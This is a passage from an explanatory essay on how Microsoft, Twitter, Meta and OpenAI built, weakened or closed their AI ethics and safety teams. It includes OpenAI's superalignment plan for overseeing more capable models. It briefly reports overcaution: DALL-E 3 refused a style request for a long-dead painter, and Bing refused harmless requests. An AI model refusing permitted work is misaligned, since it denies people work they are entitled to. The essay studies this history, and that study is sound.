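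The wider layoffs do not explain much about the closure on their own. Mackie (2023) notes in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* that the company eliminated other whole teams in the same round, including those behind AltspaceVR and the Mixed Reality Toolkit, two virtual-reality projects. But seven salaries are trivial beside $11 billion, and Microsoft did not cite cost when it defended the closure. Mackie attributes it largely to pressure from Nadella and Scott. The recording supports this for the October transfers, which Montgomery was explaining, but it is weaker evidence about the decision to lay off the last seven people five months later.

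### The memo on living artists

In 2022 the team was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. It tested one of these products, Bing Image Creator, and wrote a memo about the results. Bing Image Creator uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to turn a written description into a picture.

The researchers had typed an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, and found the resulting images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". They predicted that artists would complain and that the publicity would hurt Microsoft, the artists and anyone with a financial stake in their work. They thought the risk was serious enough that Microsoft should address it before its brand suffered.

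In the memo, the researchers also objected to a change in OpenAI's terms that gave users full ownership of the images they made. They thought it "ethically suspect" to tell users they owned an image if the tool had in effect copied someone's work. They added that few artists had probably agreed to have their work used as training data, and that many did not know how easily others could now produce variations of it.

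Much of this appealed to Microsoft's self-interest, which is how ethics workers without authority usually argue. The researchers suggested several remedies, including blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace where a user who searched for an artist's name would see that artist's own work for sale.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and released the tool in a handful of countries anyway. The release came in October 2022, the month of the reorganisation. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts may be accurate, since the company could have responded in ways the researchers had not proposed.

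Microsoft did offer a weaker form of the name block. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quotes the tool's FAQ, in which Microsoft promised to let living artists report their names so that it could limit the images associated with them. Artists had to hear about this option and ask for it, whereas the memo's proposal would have protected every living artist from the start. A later help page, Microsoft's *What is Image Creator?*, mentions celebrities and organisations alongside living artists.

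A year later, OpenAI announced a rule similar to the one in the memo, saying it had designed DALL-E 3, its next image model, to decline requests for the style of a living artist (quoted in Craner, 2023). Craner, who runs workshops on AI, found that the model also refused to make him a painting in the style of Matisse, who died in 1954. Bing was using DALL-E 3 by October 2023 (PetaPixel, *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’*, 2023).

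OpenAI's adoption of the rule is good evidence that the team's request was practical, though nothing published links the rule to the memo. The rule is easy to get around. In tests for Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping*, detailed descriptions could still produce images that evoked certain styles, and the concept artist Reid Southen said the protections felt like "a charade". The team's proposal also relied on artists' names, so it would have had the same weakness.

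The memo's forecast was partly right. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, for training on more than 12 million of Getty's pictures without permission. The lawsuit was close to the researchers' point about consent, but it was against another company. Microsoft's own embarrassments involved famous characters more than living artists. In October 2023 users used Bing to make pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the 9/11 attacks, and soon others complained that Bing was refusing harmless requests. The next month Microsoft adjusted the tool again after users created fake Disney posters, according to *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

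In both cases the company seems to have changed the product after release and bad publicity, the sequence the memo had tried to avoid. Still, an executive who guessed in 2022 that Microsoft could survive the complaints was probably right. The team had framed its warning as one about the brand, so it was easy to discount for anyone who thought the brand could withstand the complaints.

### Microsoft's defence

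Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. In a longer statement to Meyer, reported in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), it said that it had expanded the office and that adjusting team structures could make them more effective.

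Crampton wrote in May 2023 that Microsoft had invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells business customers access to OpenAI's models. It had also moved former ethics and society staff into user research and design teams, to give those teams their own specialists, before closing what remained of the ethics and society team. She wrote that a "single team or a single discipline" could not meet the company's objectives, so it had followed the model it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. Each main business group had a senior leader for responsible AI, supported by a network of trained "champions" who did this alongside their other work.

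Montgomery had given staff much the same account in October, when he spoke of moving the work into product teams, so Microsoft did not invent it after the bad press. He had also told them why the change was happening at that time, which Crampton's post leaves out. A company can believe that embedded staff are more effective and also want fewer people able to slow it down.

The comparison with security has a flaw. Microsoft keeps a central AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) presents the team's independence from product teams as a strength. If testers need that independence, people looking for social harm probably do too. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft some years earlier and found ethical principles embedded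 across the company. She told Meyer that she doubted the company's ethics work would last unless it also had a central team.

### What the later figures show

The figures support the claim about staffing reasonably well. In May 2023 Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) puts the number at over 400 by the end of that year, more than half of them full time. If the company counted the same way both times, its full-time responsible AI staff grew from 129 to more than 200 within about a year, an increase far larger than the seven jobs it had cut.

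The additional members included reassigned employees as well as new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the total at the equivalent of about 300 full-time jobs, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce, in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). It also complained that the company defined the work too broadly by including research on when programmers find code suggestions helpful. The group was mainly concerned with extreme risks, which were not the ethics and society team's speciality either.

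At its peak of 30 people, the team would have made up nearly a quarter of Microsoft's full-time responsible AI staff of May 2023. It is hard to tell from the totals what kind of work the team did, and a company could replace all 30 with compliance staff and report no decline.

The 2024 report listed growth in headcount among its key takeaways. The 2025 and 2026 lists feature tools, safeguards and reviews instead, and the reports describe a system that now does some of the team's old work. According to the 2025 report, the Office of Responsible AI decides which new policies the company needs, and a Responsible AI engineering team writes tools and technical instructions for each one. Staff introduce these to product engineers before the policy takes effect.

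Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how policy, engineering and research staff jointly maintain guidance that turns policy into "engineering-ready implementation". It also describes an Emerging Technologies programme, launched in 2025, that advises product teams on risks that formal policy may not yet address. The former employee had described the team's work in almost the same terms. Either other staff had continued this work or Microsoft had found that it needed to rebuild it.

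Between July 2025 and June 2026, product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, close to 50 a week. The office's programme for sensitive uses handled more than 450 cases. To handle this volume, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't show how often a reviewer delayed or changed a release.

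The company also reports that all of its serious AI incidents in 2024 involved people trying to misuse its products, rather than malfunction or ordinary use. That is a point in its favour, but Microsoft decides what counts as an incident. Someone who types a painter's name into an image generator is using it in an ordinary way, and the harm to the painter may never be recorded as an incident.

### What went with the team

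In one respect, the people who kept their jobs have more leverage inside Microsoft than the ethics and society team ever had. A product team must now complete an impact assessment and a review before it releases a generative AI system, whereas playing Judgment Call was voluntary. The rules office can also cite legal requirements, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, which a product manager can't dismiss as a matter of taste. Microsoft analysed more than 100 existing and proposed laws when it rewrote the Responsible AI Standard for 2026.

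The team was particularly good at spotting harms that no rule yet covered. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gives special scrutiny to a use of AI if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Copying a living painter's style does not clearly meet any of these tests. One could argue that losing a livelihood means losing a life opportunity, but Microsoft's example is a system that decides who gets healthcare first. The team raised the problem because its members had tried the image generator before launch and thought about who might object. One member told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products, and that "we've exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

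Some of this ability must have survived in the people who moved to other teams. Microsoft has not published how many of them still do ethics work, or whether any can raise a concern above the product's manager. Since 2025 the Emerging Technologies programme has done some of the same work, but its published examples are new capabilities, such as AI systems that remember their users or operate a computer. Image generators that imitate painters were no longer a new problem by then, though the problem remained unsolved for the artists.

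The ethics and society team lacked independence because it depended on Montgomery, an executive with AI products to deliver whose own leaders were telling him to ship faster. He announced both the team's reduction and its closure. The Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's AI rules, answered to Microsoft's president and remained open when speed became the priority.

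## Layoffs and absorption at Twitter and Meta, 2022–23

Twitter removed its AI ethics team in a single round of layoffs, four months before Microsoft laid off the last of its ethics and society team. Meta broke up one team in September 2022 and another in November 2023, but most of their members moved, or expected to move, to other groups.

### Twitter's audits

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team had no connection with Facebook's parent company, Meta. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, had previously run Parity, a startup that advised firms on the responsible use of AI.

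The team's best-known project began with complaints from users. Twitter's software automatically cropped photographs that did not fit the preview space. In September 2020 several users posted examples in which the software had kept a lighter-skinned person in the frame and cut out a darker-skinned one. One user ran 92 trials, too few to settle the matter. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) carried out a much larger test inside the company, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter*.

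The software used a saliency model, a program that predicts which parts of a picture people will look at. It scored points on a grid laid over the photograph, picked the highest-scoring point and cropped around it. To test the model, Yee and colleagues collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnicity. They sorted the photographs into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they ran 10,000 trials, each time putting one random photograph from each group side by side and noting which person the model picked. Their standard was demographic parity, under which the model should pick the two groups about equally often.

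The model picked women over men by a wide margin and white people over Black people by a smaller one. It picked a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time (±1 percentage point). The ratio of the Black men's rate to the white women's was about 0.57, where parity would be 1.

The racial preference depended partly on how the researchers set up the test. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the top scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, but the preference for women remained. They suspected contrast was responsible, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. They also found little support for a complaint that the software focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs of each gender, the crop missed the head at most three times, because of details such as a jersey number.

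Yee and colleagues advised Twitter to drop this kind of cropping altogether instead of adjusting the model to reduce the disparities. The software always chose the single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score produced the same crop every time someone posted the picture. Even a model that treated all groups equally would take away the user's choice of who stayed in the frame.

Twitter largely followed the team's advice. By the time the paper came out in May 2021, Twitter's phone apps were showing most ordinary photographs whole. It is less clear how much credit the team deserves. Executives had publicly promised in October 2020, soon after the first complaints, to rely less on automated cropping, so the audit supported a decision they were already leaning towards. The company probably gave up little by showing whole photographs. The team changed a product that millions of people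 used, but nothing suggests that it had to overcome a refusal, so this is weak evidence that it had power within the company.

The researchers published their code, and later in 2021 the team invited outsiders to look for harms the audit had missed. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. Gizmodo describes Twitter's bounty for algorithmic bias as the first of its kind. The winning entry showed that the cropping model was also biased toward faces that looked younger and slimmer.

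The team's work on politics examined something more valuable to Twitter, the algorithm that chooses and orders posts in users' timelines. Twitter had kept a random control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a feed that showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to measure how much further the algorithm spread political posts. In six of the seven countries studied, it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Conservatives had been accusing social media companies of suppressing them, mostly through content moderation, which the experiment did not examine. The result was also awkward for Twitter, because it showed that the company's main product gave some parties an advantage. Twitter still let its staff publish the paper, less than a year after Google dismissed Gebru.

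### The change of owner

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and completed the purchase on 27 October. The ethics team spent those months expecting to lose their jobs. Six former employees told Wired that they had rushed out their research before the takeover, according to Business Insider. One said, "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists." By late October the team had paused its work. "We were told clearly not to rock the boat," Chowdhury said, according to ForkLog. She added that the team had done new research on political bias that could help social networks avoid unfairly penalising people for their views.

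Musk removed senior executives and dissolved the board before laying off other staff, as Futurism notes. He fired Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, who had been chief technology officer in 2020 and had put his name to the promise about cropping. On 4 November Twitter laid off about half of its employees. Joan Deitchman, a senior manager on the ethics team, wrote on Twitter that the team was gone, along with its work on algorithmic transparency and amplification. Amnesty International USA (2022) objected that Twitter had reportedly laid off its human rights team too.

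Musk said that Twitter had no choice but to lay off staff because it was losing more than $4 million a day. Cutting every team equally would have left about half of the ethics team, but Twitter kept almost none of it because someone had decided that the company could do without this kind of work.

Chowdhury thought the new leadership misunderstood the team. In a Wired interview excerpted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), where she became a fellow, she complained that people saw ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when their work was scientific. Her team had published findings that the timeline favoured the right, which gave Musk little reason to see the team as part of that agenda. He closed it even though he had been calling for Twitter to make its algorithm more transparent, which was one of the things the team was working on. The team never got to negotiate over these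 shared aims, because the managers who knew its work had left or were about to.

Twitter became somewhat more transparent without the team when it published part of its recommendation code in March 2023. But outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on two million real accounts with the code alone. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of the platform (by then called X) during the 2024 US presidential election, had to use fake accounts to record what the algorithm showed them. One of its measures was inspired by the earlier Twitter study. The 2024 study found that a new account's recommendations quickly filled with like-minded voices after the account followed a few partisan sources.

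### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Two months before the layoffs at Twitter, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which studied how the company's products might harm society. The team had roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethicists, and seems to have begun after the 2016 US presidential election. It worked with product groups on request and relied on persuasion, much as Microsoft's team did. For example, according to PC Gamer, it advised Facebook's dating service not to let users filter people by race.

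Taylor's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022) notes that Margaret Gould Stewart, a Facebook vice president, had praised the Responsible Innovation team in a public post only a year before Meta disbanded it. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's goals but thought that groups dedicated to particular issues would serve them better than one general team. Most members were likely to get other jobs at the company, though People Matters reports that Meta did not guarantee them.

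Money may also have played a part. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already warned that year of a severe recession and announced plans to stop hiring. In November, Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its workforce. VentureBeat notes that the layoffs included an entire 50-person research team called Probability, which worked on machine-learning infrastructure. Meta was evidently willing to close technical teams too, so the closure of Responsible Innovation does not by itself show hostility to ethics work.

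### What Responsible AI was allowed to study

Meta's other team, Responsible AI, had a larger budget, but its job was much narrower than its name suggests. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) traces how this came about.

Facebook founded the team in April 2018, weeks after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of its users. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to examine what the company's algorithms were doing to society. Quiñonero Candela was an unusually senior choice, having built many of the systems that Facebook used to target advertisements and rank posts. The team started with five people, who planned to write guidelines for product groups and hoped eventually to assess Facebook's AI projects and stop those that broke the guidelines. An early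 proposal was to hide comments expressing extreme opinions unless a user chose to see them. Former employees said it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow.

In August 2018 Donald Trump and other Republicans accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. On 20 September Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the team began, and by the end of the meeting AI bias was the team's top priority. The team got more money and staff. It developed Fairness Flow, a tool engineers can use to check whether a model is less accurate for some groups of users than for others. In Hao's account, leaders liked this work because it answered Republican complaints and prepared the company for laws against discrimination by algorithms. Facebook disputed this and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

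The work on bias was valuable. Facebook was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for bias, and the US housing department was accusing it of using race to decide who saw housing advertisements. But the company's most notorious problems came from ranking models that promoted whatever increased engagement, meaning how much people click, comment and share. Its own researchers had been documenting the consequences for years. According to a 2016 internal presentation, Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the occasions on which people joined extremist groups. A task force formed in 2017 found that reducing polarisation would also reduce engagement, and Facebook did not adopt most of its proposals.

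The Responsible AI team never had a mandate to work on the recommendation systems. Quiñonero Candela told Hao that this was the job of other teams. Facebook's press office gave her a list of its other initiatives on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation, and she confirmed that no team had that job. Chowdhury, who had not yet joined Twitter, read a description of the team's work for Hao's article and was surprised that it covered fairness and inclusion but ignored "the very real issues happening today".

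Even on bias, the Responsible AI team could not require product groups to use Fairness Flow, and Facebook still tied those groups' pay to engagement and growth. The staff of Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global policy, had more power. They reviewed models that detected misinformation and could hold up their release. According to the Responsible AI team's guidance, if conservatives post more misinformation than liberals, a fair detector will flag more conservative posts. Kaplan's staff thought that a fair detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff once blocked a detector of medical misinformation after it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern of such behaviour, and many of the incidents took place before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow.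 Still, the group that could stop a model in the name of fairness was the policy department, whose concerns included relations with Republicans.

### The break-up of Responsible AI

In its submission to the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Later that month, reporters learned that the company was splitting up the team. According to Verdict, most members moved to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed in February to build products that generate text and images, and the rest moved to the division that runs its AI infrastructure.

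Meta said it was putting more resources into generative AI. A month earlier, it had begun offering advertisers tools that produce images and text. International Business Times' *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* quotes a spokesman, Jon Carvill, as saying that the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the team's former members would continue to support this work across Meta.

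Embedding the staff may have been an improvement, since Responsible AI had spent years offering product groups a test that they could ignore. But Schroepfer had told Hao in 2021 that although product groups would take on more of the work as a field matured, "the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest research. Generative AI was not yet a mature field in 2023, so his reason still applied. Hao's 2021 reporting had also exposed a weakness in distributing the work. A Facebook spokesperson told her that several teams shared the work on how ranking spreads misinformation, but no team had a mandate to change the systems that recommended it.

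The staff of Responsible AI fared far better after their team closed than Chowdhury's did. They kept their salaries, and some may have gained influence by joining Meta's highest-priority group. They lost a manager responsible for concerns about all of the company's AI, and a reason to examine systems that their new group did not build. Chowdhury's team had a broader remit, which it used to examine Twitter's central product, and it could publish its findings. Executives had granted it that freedom, and after they left, nothing obliged the next owner to respect it. The team's good record did not help, because Musk had not asked for the work and could end it without anyone's agreement.

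### Risk reviewers, 2025–26

Neither of Meta's teams could block a launch, but the company's privacy and integrity reviewers could. They assessed whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or help falsehoods spread, and a product group could not release an update to billions of users without their approval. Current and former employees said that Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the privacy reviews.

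In 2025 Meta began to automate this work. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, based on internal documents, that software would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments. A product group fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the group must do about them. The group then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product group generally decides whether to request a human review.

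Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the software's decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, had led a team whose job was to raise questions that product managers have little reason to ask. He thought some automation would help, but pointed out that Meta does not judge product managers mainly on privacy, and said that similar self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking.

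Meta's European headquarters in Ireland kept control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. This fits what the ethics workers in the opening section said about the strength of legal requirements. It also suggests that a law's wording matters greatly, since the American agreement required a review and Meta evidently concluded that software could do most of it.

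Meta then laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation in October 2025. Most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had made the results more accurate and reliable. He called the changes a "natural next step", according to People Matters.

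By March 2026, Meta had turned its privacy review into a broader programme built around AI. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026) wrote that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". The software fills in forms, points out legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. Checking code that early is an improvement on having a reviewer see a product only when it is nearly finished. But under the old system, somebody outside the product group had to approve a launch, and a reviewer could refuse for a reason that nobody had written into a rule.

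Meta then cut about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026, as *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) had reported in advance. The company cancelled a second wave of layoffs that summer because its AI agents had underdelivered, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). The software that reviews product risks does a narrower job and may do it well, but the evidence is mostly Meta's own, since the company audits the software's decisions.

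## OpenAI's superalignment team, 2023–24

OpenAI's superalignment team had a published claim on its company's resources, unlike the teams at Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta. In announcing the team in July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the problem the team would study, and it named one of its founders to co-lead the team. Ten months later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI closed the team within days.

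### The problem and the people

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act as people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) concerns the harder problem of aligning systems much more capable than the people in charge of them. Developers at the time relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of the team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview that a superhuman model might write a million lines of complex code, and the raters would have no idea what it did.

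OpenAI wrote that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI, and that one could arrive before the end of the decade. Its four-year plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to let that system work on the rest of the problem. The team first had to learn how to train a model on tasks too hard for people to judge, for instance by having AI systems help evaluate one another. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

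Every part of this plan involved training and running models, so compute mattered far more to this team than it had to Microsoft's ethics and society team, whose methods included workshops and a card game.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, who had joined in 2021 and already ran the company's alignment research. Leike said that most of his previous group had moved to the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Sutskever also sat on OpenAI's board. Mitchell and Gebru had reported to a sympathetic manager at Google, but neither had held a position comparable to Sutskever's.

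The superalignment team had no say over product launches. OpenAI left the safety of ChatGPT and its other current models to different staff, and the team mainly needed management to give it resources for its experiments.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike wrote at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", and it would have been a large commitment compared with any company's ethics or safety work, though how large depends on how one reads the pledge.

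The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases would not increase it. Readers easily missed this limit. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, a newsletter for people who follow the subject closely, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". After the team closed, Quartz also wrote of 20% of the company's computing power without mentioning the limit.

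This example shows how much the limit matters, using invented figures because OpenAI has not published the real ones. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and its compute in the next four years was 100, 200, 400 and 800 units. Each cell below gives the units that would go to alignment and, in brackets, their share of the company's compute that year.

| How one reads the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
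|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
| 20% of all compute, including new purchases | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |

OpenAI's sentence most naturally means a total of 20 units over the four years. If the company spread them evenly, alignment's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% as the company grew. Someone who overlooked "secured to date" would expect 300 units, fifteen times as many.

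A fixed amount also gave OpenAI a reason to wait. In the illustration, the 20 units would take up a fifth of the company's compute in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. Even a company that fully intended to honour the pledge could use a smaller share of its compute by doing so late, but researchers with a four-year deadline needed their processors early. OpenAI published no schedule showing when the team would receive them.

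OpenAI also did not specify who would receive the compute. It promised the 20% to the problem and called the superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Work elsewhere in the company could therefore count towards the total, and nobody had defined which work qualified. The word "secured" was also vague, because a company may have contracts for processors that it will not receive for years. Unlike a budget, the pledge did not give the team an amount of compute it could demand in any particular month.

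### What the team received

After the team closed, about half a dozen people familiar with its work described its budget to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company.

One of them said that OpenAI had never set a clear metric for the 20%. Nobody had told the team whether to expect a fifth of the compute every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team received compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and got far less than the public pledge had led people to expect. A four-year promise would have had to last through sixteen of these reviews, with other groups asking for the same processors at each one.

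Between reviews, researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn's questions, and OpenAI did not comment on the story.

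All of the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it seems, because the promise covered 48 months and the team existed for only ten of them. By May 2024, the team would have received about 4 of the 20 units in the illustration if OpenAI was providing the compute evenly, and very little if it planned to provide most of it in the fourth year.

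The refused requests are better evidence. If OpenAI had been saving the compute for later, it could have told the team so, and it evidently did not. Aschenbrenner went further, telling Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep the commitment. He had reason to resent the company, which had fired him by then, but he also knew what the team had expected, since OpenAI credits him as a contributor to the announcement. He said people could reasonably disagree about how much compute the work deserved, but he objected to OpenAI breaking a commitment it had made publicly and used to recruit people. He thought the company had made the commitment because it recognised that something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research.

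Kahn does not report how often OpenAI turned down other teams' requests for processors. Processors were scarce and everyone wanted more, so it is hard to say whether managers singled out the superalignment team or treated it like any other research group. But even equal treatment would have departed from OpenAI's announcement, which presented the team's work as critical to the company's mission.

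In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, as a stand-in for people trying to control a system more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

### The board crisis of November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the middle of 2023, when Sutskever took on the new team, he had begun to doubt that OpenAI could handle its responsibilities with Altman in charge, according to reporting excerpted on Slashdot. The research programme he had accepted therefore depended on the goodwill of managers he was losing faith in.

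In November the board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the decision, and the board chose him to deliver the news. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and an ally of Altman, resigned. According to Fortune (2024), the journalist Kara Swisher described two camps, one around Altman and Brockman and the other around Sutskever and Helen Toner, another director. The camps did not divide neatly into product and safety. Fortune (2024), citing the New York Times, reports that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his management and shared her concerns with the directors, who relied on them in part when they removed him. But she was also involved in refusing compute to the superalignment team.

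Most of the staff sided with Altman, as did the investors, and the company rehired him within days. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. He and several other directors then left the board.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the board had lost confidence that Altman would share safety-relevant information candidly, and that the board's safety-minded members then lost their own positions. Altman's supporters can point out that the board later oversaw an investigation that cleared him, after which he rejoined the board in March 2024. But an investigation into whether his conduct justified firing him would not have settled whether he gave enough weight to safety.

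The crisis is the only one of these cases in which people worried about safety held a company's highest formal authority and used it. They lost that authority within a week because it depended on having a company to govern, and the employees and investors who objected could take their labour and money elsewhere. The staff revolt showed how much leverage employees could have, but the safety researchers did not hold that leverage. According to Aschenbrenner, Leike was one of the two most senior people who did not sign the employees' letter. Aschenbrenner did not sign it either, although he thought the directors had lost too much trust to stay.

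Sutskever remained chief scientist on paper. In mid-March Altman told an interviewer that Sutskever was fine but declined to discuss his role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Some reports suggested that Sutskever was still co-leading the superalignment team remotely. Kahn's sources denied this, saying that he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, had no access to the team's research and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. They thought he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

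Five of the sources told Kahn that the compute problems grew worse after the crisis. One disagreed and said they had troubled the team from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly true, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. But if the five are right, Sutskever's standing had been protecting the team, and the team suffered when he lost it. If the shortage was just as bad before November, even a chief scientist with a seat on the board could not obtain the compute OpenAI had publicly promised.

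### The firings of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team. The article relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what information either man had allegedly leaked.

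The Decoder wondered whether the case was connected to Q*, an OpenAI project that had been the subject of the company's one major recent leak. About two months later, Aschenbrenner gave Patel a much less dramatic account. He said that in 2023 he had written a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He sent it to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said this was normal practice at the company.

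Aschenbrenner said that when he and others pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential information, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–28. He replied that this was no secret, because the superalignment announcement had already set a four-year horizon. The dates support him, since four years from July 2023 is July 2027. But OpenAI had told the public when it hoped to solve an alignment problem and that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so a line stating when it expected to build AGI could have told an outsider slightly more. It is unclear whether anyone would normally lose a job over that difference.

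Aschenbrenner thought that the underlying cause of his dismissal was an earlier memo. He had written that OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its models and research secrets was "egregiously insufficient", and had shown this to a few colleagues and managers, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later the company suffered what he described as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, and management was angry with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him that he would have received only a warning for the leak if he had not already had this one.

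By his account, the meeting that led to his dismissal covered more than a document. A lawyer asked how soon he thought AGI would arrive, whether governments should be involved, what he had been doing during the board crisis, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he had not immediately remembered who had received the document, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked.

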